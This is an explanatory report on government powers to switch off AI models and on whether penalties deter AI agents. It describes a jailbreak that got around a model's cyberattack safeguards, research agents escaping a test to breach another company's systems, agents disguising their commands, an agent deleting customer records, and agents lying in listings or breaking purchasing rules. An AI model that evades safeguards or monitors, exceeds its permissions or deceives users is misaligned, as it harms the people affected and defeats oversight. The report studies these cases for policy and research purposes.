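A government can order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it can do little about a copy on an unknown computer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to order Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew the models from all customers worldwide, and most customers did not get access back until 1 July.

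In 2023, an order from Italy's privacy regulator led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about a month. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* overlooks this case when it calls the American order the first time a government has blocked access to a live model, though the American order affected every country rather than just one.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

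Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June, three days before the order. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that got around some of its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

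The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, including Fable 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

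This was much faster than the twelve days OpenAI needed to stop its own agents in July, mainly because Commerce already knew which models it wanted shut down and who ran them. The order also had a much broader effect than its text required. An American hospital lost access to Fable because Anthropic couldn't distinguish it from a foreign hospital.

Gartner thinks the immediate damage was limited because Fable had been live for only three days. Anthropic automatically redirected some requests to its older models, but Gartner advised companies not to rely on this, because a substitute may do worse work, apply different safety rules or use tools differently. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns of interruptions for companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. Such a company could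 have come to depend on Fable without anyone choosing it.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

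The published letter does not fit the law neatly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it meant. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

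It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets an answer. Sending the model weights abroad would probably count as an export, and so would releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, under the "deemed export" rule. But a customer never receives the weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

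The government could reply that customers can extract much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. It could also argue that some answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal basis at least plausible on its face, but says a ban on all foreign access would need evidence that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The Harvard essay is more sceptical, and its objection that mere potential access has not counted as a release seems strong. A legal-technology company sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the next developer to get such a letter may face the same uncertainty.

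### Why the order ended

The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

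By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

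The two sides still disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak (a technique for bypassing safeguards) gave users a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had obtained only one demonstration of an exploit, and that every model it tested could produce the same one, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this claim, but outsiders could check it. If it is true, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could have used the other models still on sale.

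### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The US Congress has not given any department an explicit power to shut down a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face.

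The bill would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply only if the company running the system offers it to others, for example through an API, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

Read literally, the revenue test would exempt every new model. Fable 5 didn't exist in 2025 and so had no revenue that year, which means the bill would not have covered it in June 2026 unless DHS counted revenue from Anthropic's earlier models. DHS could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year. The bill may also exempt a developer that only publishes weights for download, though such a developer couldn't shut down the downloaded copies even if the bill covered it.

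Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

After the events of June, the ability to suspend particular accounts or users matters most, because it lets a developer stop a few people without cutting off everyone else.

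DHS could issue an emergency order after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident would be covered if the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down; hid an ability, intention or action from a monitor; did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage; or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario"). The last category is very broad, so its effect would depend heavily on how DHS used it.

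The company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That is slow for AI agents, since OpenAI's agents entered and left Hugging Face's systems in under three days.

An order has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to carry it out, tell users how it might affect them where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records of what the system did. Investigators could then examine the model, and the company could restore it if the order proved mistaken.

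The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This process is clearer than the one Anthropic had in June, but the official who gave the order would also decide whether to reconsider it, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

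At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, it will have to be reintroduced.

### The exclusion for testing

The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the breach that prompted it began inside a test. DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and another company's servers aren't one. OpenAI could answer that the runs were still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

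Even if DHS won that argument, the bill would still cover only systems that a company makes available to third parties. Nearly all of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone. DHS might therefore have been able to order OpenAI to shut down GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but not the model that did most of the damage. Anthropic's four incidents also happened during tests.

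It makes sense to exclude some tests, because researchers deliberately give models opportunities to sabotage a shutdown. If developers had to report every time a model succeeded, they would have a reason to stop running these tests. The bill could protect this work by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. As written, it might not have applied to the July breach. It probably wouldn't have applied to the June jailbreak either, because people caused it and the model wasn't pursuing a goal of its own.

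### The penalty for defying an order

DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for a violation of the emergency provisions, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The larger figure is less daunting for the biggest developers than it sounds. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026:

$17 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $185 million a day

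$20 million ÷ $185 million ≈ 11%

If a model brought in more than about 11% of the company's revenue, and a shutdown would lose all of that, paying the fine would cost less than obeying the order. The break-even point is probably higher, because some customers would move to the company's other models and the shutdown would free up expensive chips. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would defy a federal judge to save money, so the fine matters mainly in the days before a court acts.

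A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the same fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. Tying the penalty to revenue, as the EU does, would avoid this disparity.

### Powers in other places

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | What the authority could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Require a licence for foreign access to a model | In force; their use against remote access is legally disputed |
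| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a covered company to slow or stop a model | In a House committee |
| EU AI Act | Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU | In force; the power has applied since 2 August 2026 |
| California's Executive Order N-9-26 | Have state agencies draft rules, including a kill switch | Order in force; creates no shutdown power itself |
| UK amendments | Let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems | Proposed |

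The EU has the clearest power in force. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, or 102 days of the top American penalty.

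The Commission can evaluate a model and discuss remedies with the provider first, so the process is better suited to a persistent fault than to an attack in progress. A withdrawal from the EU market would also leave the model running elsewhere. The Act generally exempts testing a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could face the same argument as DHS about agents that escape from a test.

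In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. On 18 September 2026 he revived the idea by telling state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) refers to AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. Five days after issuing the order, Newsom named experts to help carry it out (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

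Congress could limit what California does next. In its original form, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would make developers put their most advanced systems through a federal evaluation before deploying them. Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce another that would ban the development of superintelligent AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Both bills are mainly meant to keep dangerous models from reaching the public, not to shut down models already in use.

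In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed that ministers should be able to take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* would only allow later regulations to create such powers. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* notes that the government had not endorsed it. The cyber security bill it would amend had reached the House of Lords by August, and Lord Clement-Jones has proposed similar powers there.

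Shutting down a British data centre wouldn't stop a model hosted abroad, and many British companies use American models this way. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* therefore argues that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. In June, British customers lost access to Fable because of a decision in Washington, and a British switch would not have helped them.

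### Services and people that depend on a model

Fable had been on the market for only three days, so it is a poor guide to how disruptive it would be to switch off an established model. The Pentagon's switch to other models is a better guide. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). So even with strong reasons to hurry, it may have had up to a third of the work left to move after three months.

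Suppose a hospital uses an agent to read incoming test results and alert a doctor to the urgent ones. If the model goes offline on a Friday evening, the results keep arriving, but nobody reads them until someone notices the outage. Gartner expects some processes to "fail back" to humans when no other model is good enough. This works only if the hospital still has staff on duty who know how to do the job. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries had to postpone operations. Withdrawing a widely used model could have similar effects on hospitals that had done nothing wrong.

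Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rules. The emergency provisions don't mention that risk separately. An order to shut down a model used in hospitals might be disproportionate, but DHS would probably have to make the first judgment about that quickly.

Some people also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion or a style of conversation they relied on, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. They had about two weeks' notice, whereas an emergency order might give none. Their distress is not a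 good reason to keep a dangerous model running, but it still matters, and a government could reduce it by letting people export their conversations.

### False alarms and misuse

Some false alarms are the price of acting in time. If p is the probability that a shutdown prevents a disaster, a simple test is whether:

p × cost of the disaster > cost of the shutdown

If a week without the model would cost its users $300 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion, the shutdown is justified when its chance of preventing the disaster is above 3%. At 4%, the government would be right to give the order even though 96 out of 100 such orders would prevent nothing. People would reasonably call most of those orders mistakes afterwards.

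Someone has to estimate p, and an official who dislikes the company may estimate it too high. Anthropic had been in a public dispute with the administration for months, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Kahn also reports that Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic should have expected a government to take it seriously when it repeatedly described its product as a weapon.

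None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but it is very hard to show that it wasn't when the government has no published standard for using this power. The lack of a standard also gives the government leverage after the order has ended. Anthropic warned in its prospectus for investors that similar actions could recur, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and a developer might understandably not want to test that after June.

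Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a transparent process for using it. The AI Kill Switch Act partly meets this condition by requiring a report to Congress and allowing court review. An independent first appeal and an expiry date would help more, because a wrongly accused developer would otherwise have to rely on the department that accused it.

### Smaller steps and substitutes

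A government can reduce the cost of false alarms by ordering something less than a full shutdown. If disabling one capability for a week cost users $30 million instead of $300 million, and prevented the same disaster, the order would be justified even if the disaster had only a 0.3% chance of happening. The AI Kill Switch Act lists such measures, including slowing a model down, restricting a capability, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would have to consider requiring companies to be able to take these measures in response to a credible risk, before any incident had occurred, but it could decide against this.

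The June dispute ended with a measure of this kind, a classifier that blocks one technique and sends the request to an older model. If Anthropic's account is right, the government could have asked for the classifier and left Fable running, but if Sacks's is right, it did ask, and Anthropic acted only because of the order. Either way, the classifier took time to build. When an agent is doing serious damage, it makes more sense to stop it completely and then partly restore it than to wait for a precise remedy.

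Customers can also prepare for a shutdown order. Gartner recommends ranking every process that uses a model by how critical it is, how much it does without supervision and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The hospital might have a second model ready for the test results and let less urgent paperwork wait. A substitute from another developer is preferable, because an earlier version of the same model may share the fault that led to the order. The substitute also needs regular testing on real work. If thousands of companies switch to the same substitute on the same evening, its developer may not have enough chips to serve them all, so the hospital still needs a doctor who can read the results.

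## Whether the threat of a penalty deters an agent

The threat of a penalty works only if it changes an agent's choice before the agent acts, while shutdown works whatever the agent is like. In experiments, threats have made some AI agents obey a rule and others break it more often. One agent usually offended again on its next turn after a penalty.

### What a threat needs in order to work

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent knows the rule and the penalty when it makes its choice. Models are trained on a great deal of legal text, so the mail-order company's support agent may well know that deleting customer records can be illegal. But it won't know about a recent fine unless someone has added that information to its instructions or memory, and the harness may later drop the text, as happened to Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval.

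For a penalty to deter an agent, the agent must also expect to be caught, and its expectation can be far from the truth. While breaking into a real company, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated. If it believed this, no real penalty could have deterred it.

The agent also has to want to avoid the penalty. Most people dislike losing money or liberty, whatever else they want. A language model's goals depend on its training and instructions, which may give it no reason to avoid a penalty.

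Finally, a penalty deters an agent only if the agent bears it or cares about whoever does. The instance that broke the rule has usually ended before any penalty is imposed, and an instance concerned only with its present task loses nothing if the company restricts later instances. Having many copies weakens the threat further, because ending one of 1,000 instances working towards the same goal removes only a thousandth of the workforce. The blogger flecart, who compared the punishments in the Italian penal code with what could be done to AI agents, thinks fines could work if an agent had a lasting identity and its money were tied to some notion of its well-being. Some proposals would give agents their own assets for this reason.

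The last condition is easier to meet if the agent's job is to save its owner money. A fine on the owner then counts against the agent's goal, even if the instance no longer exists when the fine is due.

An agent that weighs costs against benefits will obey the rule if:

p × S × w > g

Here p is the chance of being caught, S is the size of the penalty, w is the weight the agent gives the penalty, and g is the gain from breaking the rule. If w is 1, the agent gives a dollar lost to the penalty the same weight as a dollar gained from breaking the rule.

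Suppose breaking a rule gains $10,000, the penalty is $50,000 and the chance of being caught is 0.5. The expected penalty is $25,000, which deters a person who gives penalties a weight of 1. An agent that gives them a weight of 0.1 counts the expected penalty as only $2,500 and breaks the rule. Catching that agent every time would raise the figure only to $5,000. If the chance of being caught stayed at 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000 to deter it. No penalty is large enough to deter an agent that gives penalties a weight of 0.

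Authorities can choose S and spend money to raise p. But researchers have to infer a given model's w from what agents do, and w may change with the wording of a prompt.

### The CoordX experiments

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared punishing AI agents with blocking their harmful actions. They built a simulated town of ten agents, all running the same Grok model. The agents could talk, work and vote, and they had tools for four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Each agent took one turn per game hour, and a run lasted two or three game days. The town was modelled on Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a population of Grok agents died out within four days. The researchers carried out 79 runs across four studies and registered their hypotheses before each study.

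In Study 1, software checked every action before it took effect. When it blocked all four crime tools, the agents attempted 87 crimes but committed none in any run. Recording every action with a digital signature, without enforcing anything, made no meaningful difference. In some runs the software allowed a quota of each crime, and in one of these the agents used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching.

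Studies 2 and 3 tested penalties. A victim or witness could report a crime, and if the report was proven, the offender was sanctioned at once. In one set-up, reports were proven at random, at the rate at which police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes (48.6% for intimidation). In the other, the signed record proved every report of a real crime. The table shows totals from five runs for each set-up.

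| Study and set-up | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Study 2, sanctions with uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Study 2, sanctions with certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Study 2, crime tools blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3, sanctions with uncertain proof | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
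| Study 3, sanctions with certain proof | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In Study 2 agents could report a crime only at the police station, and few made the trip. In Study 3 they could report from anywhere, and the runs in which proof was certain had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs.

The sanctions did not reform the agents. In Study 3, the offender committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run. The median time to reoffend was one game hour, or one turn.

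But 54 of those 57 sanctions went to a single agent, Anchor, which also committed 86% of the crimes. Anchor's profile, which came from Emergence World, includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and Anchor treated being reported as more conflict in its reasoning. For an agent with that goal, a penalty may have no deterrent effect or may even encourage crime. The result is good evidence that punishment fails to deter an agent instructed to cause trouble, but it provides little evidence about whether punishment would deter a support agent.

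In Study 2, by contrast, the other nine agents' crimes fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 with uncertain proof and 9 with certain proof. The difference between the two kinds of proof was similar in Study 3. This looks like deterrence, but the numbers are small and runs under identical rules varied enormously. In Study 2, one run with certain proof had 2 crimes and another had 123. Also, only the agents in the certain-proof runs read in their prompts that a reported crime "is always proven", so Hyland-Wood and colleagues can't say whether the certain proof or being told about it made the difference. Being told may well have been what mattered, since a threat can work only on an agent that knows about it.

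By the researchers' own rough calculation, crime still paid. An act of intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report cost it 210. Only about a third of crimes were reported, so the expected penalty with certain proof was:

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69

That is less than 80, so even an agent that gave the penalty full weight had no reason to stop. So the experiment can't show that agents ignore penalties large enough to give them a reason. At these values, an agent that weighed the penalty against the gain would have stopped only if victims and witnesses had reported more than about 38% of crimes. In Study 3, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, which gave victims and witnesses a reason not to report.

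In Study 4, the researchers tested what happens if whoever runs the punishments is dishonest. They divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform and judge the reports. When that organisation cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes without being punished. It upheld none of the 42 complaints agents made, but all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. A penalty can't deter agents if obeying the rule doesn't protect them from it. When each organisation checked the signed record for itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

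Two of the three authors designed the protocol behind that record, and all three designed the rule system that did the blocking. Publishing every run and the code partly makes up for this conflict of interest. But they tested only one model, in a version that does not reason before it acts, ran each set-up only three to five times, and did no significance tests. The zero for blocked crimes is nearly true by definition, because the software refused four of the agents' 39 tools and the agents had no way to attack the software. They could still use the other 35 tools to mislead and insult each other.

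### A fine as a price

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested fines on twelve models, each playing a purchasing assistant that had to recommend a supplier of toner cartridges. The agent's prompt included an environmental regulation, added by the company's legal department, that required a certified supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200, so breaking the rule would save the company $2,400.

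When the prompt stated the requirement but no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always recommended a certified supplier. Compliance fell to 34% when the researchers added a $2,400 fine and said an audit was unlikely, making the expected fine roughly $480. Compliance returned to 100% when they raised the fine to $7,200 and said an audit was likely, making the expected fine about $5,760.

The formula fits the two fines well, since $480 is less than the gain and $5,760 is more. The agent did not need to own or remember anything, because the company whose money it was trying to save would pay the fine. But the formula doesn't explain why Gemini complied when there was no fine. It seems to have followed the rule because it was a rule, until the small fine made breaking it something the company could pay for. Economists found the same effect in daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late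 after the centres introduced a fine.

Five of the twelve models complied every time, with or without the small fine. Apart from Gemini 3 Flash, only Gemma 4 had a very large drop in compliance, from 100% to 48%. The effect was more widespread when the prompt mentioned the regulation without saying what it required, with the small fine lowering compliance in half of the models.

A small fine was more effective when the prompt also said that another company had been fined. With the neutral wording, this addition raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. It may have raised the model's estimate of the chance of being caught, or just made the rule seem more serious.

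When the prompt included a board policy that put cost first, five models complied at most 4% of the time, whatever the fine. A company trying to minimise its costs would have bought the certified cartridges to avoid a likely fine of $7,200, so these models were apparently responding to the emphasis on cost without working out which option would cost least. The weight a model gives to a penalty therefore depends on the prompt, and one sentence from the deployer can reduce it to almost nothing.

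### When a penalty changed behaviour

Unlike the purchasing agents, which only read about fines, the agents in Yang, Wang and colleagues' *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) actually suffered a loss. Four models acted as merchants and wrote product listings. Under competitive pressure, they invented 63% to 80% of the features they added, despite instructions to be honest. The platform couldn't check the claims, but it could lower a merchant's star rating when customers complained, which reduced the merchant's sales.

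Losing sales barely changed the merchants' behaviour by itself. They began to change when the software added a short note after each fall in the rating, telling the merchant to watch its rating and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty. Merchants without memory went back to inventing features once their rating recovered. When a memory kept the lesson for the rest of the run, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

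Explaining in each round's prompt how lying, ratings and sales were linked was much less effective. The merchants often mentioned this link in their reasoning but still invented about half of the features they added.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. That may be right, but the note accounted for much of the change. When the researchers showed it in every round, merchants became honest even if they lost nothing by lying. No group received the same note at the same moments without a real penalty, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty added. The lower ratings also protected customers in a simpler way, by reducing the sales of merchants that kept lying. This is a form of partial incapacitation, which doesn't depend on the merchant changing its behavior.

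Satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake, so penalties can also affect honest merchants. When the system penalised every complaint strongly, honest merchants lost 9% of their sales. They lost nothing when it ignored complaints up to the level that such mistakes would produce, and it still penalised the liars.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise an experiment with public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. Reasoning models often avoided joining an institution that punished players who paid too little, while some non-reasoning models joined it and cooperated. In another game, letting agents pay to punish others helped one model's agents keep cooperating. *Law in Silico* (2025) describes a simulated society whose agents have profiles based on real social statistics. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues,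 those agents committed fewer crimes when they perceived punishments as harsher. However, an agent playing a human character may just be repeating what the model has read about how people respond to punishment.

In the clearest successes, the penalty reduced something the agent was already trying to get, such as savings or sales, and text the agent could see drew its attention to this. Anchor, by contrast, was trying to get conflict, and its penalties led to more conflict.

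### Building agents to respond to sanctions

If a model doesn't reliably give weight to penalties, a developer could design it to do so. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) argues for this using the example of a trading agent. Its owner tells it to maximise profit, and it learns by itself that manipulating the market is profitable, for instance by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. Nobody intended the crime or could reasonably have foreseen it, so a court can't fairly convict a person. The court can't meaningfully blame the agent either, because the agent has no moral understanding.

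Nerantzi and Sartor propose a separate system of sanctions whose only purpose is deterrence. It would apply to agents that assign a value to every possible outcome of an action, multiply each value by the outcome's probability, and choose the action with the highest total. Economists have long described criminals this way. Critics object that people miscalculate, and that they have rights that rule out using them merely as a means to deter crime. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that neither objection applies to a machine designed to calculate.

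In their example, honest trading is worth 2. Manipulation is worth 10 if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because detection damages the owner's reputation. With a 20% chance of detection, the agent compares 2 with:

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6

It therefore manipulates the market. A sanction of 100 changes the calculation to:

0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4

Honest trading is now the better choice. The sanction leaves a good margin, because it would still deter an agent that gave it only 0.4 of its full weight.

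Nerantzi and Sartor accept that an agent could instead be forbidden to manipulate markets, but they see two advantages in sanctions. The agent needs only one mechanism for weighing both profit and law, and it can handle cases where the law tolerates a breach if the party in breach pays. In the United States, for example, a company may generally break a contract if it pays the other side's losses, and an agent that could never break a contract would miss this option. Nerantzi and Sartor would also keep sanctions below extreme levels, partly because the authorities may blame the wrong agent and partly because breaking the law is sometimes justified in an emergency.

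The argument is fairly convincing for a trading program whose designers can enter a fine as a cost, but less so for agents built on language models, which don't reliably calculate this way, as the cartridge test showed. The example also assumes that the agent can't influence its chance of being caught. If it could cut that chance from 20% to below about 8%, manipulation would be profitable again despite the sanction. A larger sanction also makes concealment more valuable. In METR's transcripts from the July 2026 attack, some agents had already disguised which commands they ran, though only in small trials.

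Someone also has to build the mechanism into the agent. In its description of the research project *AI Crime*, the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law supports giving agents such a formula, and suggests that the only people who might be punished are those who fail to build it in or who delegate to agents carelessly.

### Agents that follow the law without a threat

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) raises three difficulties with relying on sanctions. Developers and users may not want to make agents responsive to penalties if doing so would lose them business. If agents become more capable than people, a threat to disable them may be impossible to carry out. Even a threat that people can carry out may not deter an agent, because the agent's motives may be very different from those of a person or a company.

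The alternative he considers comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In Hart's account of a healthy legal system, people use the rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct, not only to predict when they will be punished. An agent with this attitude would obey the law even when nobody was watching, so none of the quantities in the formula would matter. Memory and copies would matter much less, because every instance would start with the same disposition in its weights.

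Such an agent might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt borrows an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI all the world's laws and financial data and tells it to seek "maximum profit legally". The AI might find loopholes that no human would notice. Sanctions wouldn't help, since it would have broken no law.

But Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build such an agent. Developers still struggle to make agents follow users' instructions reliably. Agents also tend to find ways to score well on a test without doing what it was meant to measure, so an agent that passes a test of obedience to the law may have learned only to pass the test.

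In the cartridge experiment, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied at least 90% of the time when the rule was firmly worded, whatever the fine. That is roughly how a law-following agent would behave, although it doesn't show why they complied. But with the neutral wording and the small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time once the user mentioned an urgent deadline.

Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked. Under the same deadline, Qwen returned to 100%, but GPT-OSS reached only 45%, and three other models stayed at 0%. Qwen's result suggests that a model can put the law ahead of a hurried user's request, at least on one simple rule. The deadline still led most of the others to break the law, which is a serious weakness in a purchasing or support agent because users often mention deadlines.

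The agents' written explanations would expose most of these violations. Across the whole experiment, the agents mentioned the regulation in 96% of the cases where they broke it. In the rest, they recommended the cheaper supplier without mentioning it. Qwen was one of the most compliant models, but it failed to mention the regulation in 6.6% of its violations, a higher rate than most models had. A company that relies on a law-following agent therefore still has to check the agent's purchases as well as its explanations.

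Nerantzi and Sartor's worry that a law-following agent would be too rigid seems less serious. They acknowledge that techniques exist for reasoning about exceptions, and an agent could treat some legal duties as absolute and others as costs. It might always refuse to manipulate a market but recommend breaking a contract when paying compensation is cheaper. Designers would still have to decide which laws are absolute, and an agent that misclassified a criminal law as a cost would weigh the fine against the gain from breaking it.

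## Retraining, withdrawing or deleting a model that did harm

Unlike a threat, a correction can work without the agent's cooperation. The table lists six measures, from lightest to heaviest, as they would apply to the support agent that deleted 6,000 customer records.

| Measure | What changes | How widely it applies | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | The text the agent reads before each task | This company's agent, from its next session | Repeat the customer's request in many wordings |
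| Narrower permissions | What the harness or database will carry out | Every agent that uses the same account | Log in as the agent and attempt a deletion |
| Further training | The weights | Every customer who gets the new version | Test the model on situations left out of the training |
| Return to an earlier version | Which weights the servers run | Every customer the developer moves back | Run the same tests on the earlier version |
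| Withdrawal | Whether customers can use the model | Every customer of the developer | Send requests, and look for copies still running |
| Deletion | Whether the weights exist | Every copy the developer and its hosts hold | Search storage and backups |

The mail-order company can take the first two measures by itself, and they can be very effective. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary ChatGPT's harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems about as much as Codex's did. But these measures don't change the weights, so the tendency may return when somebody runs the model with other instructions.

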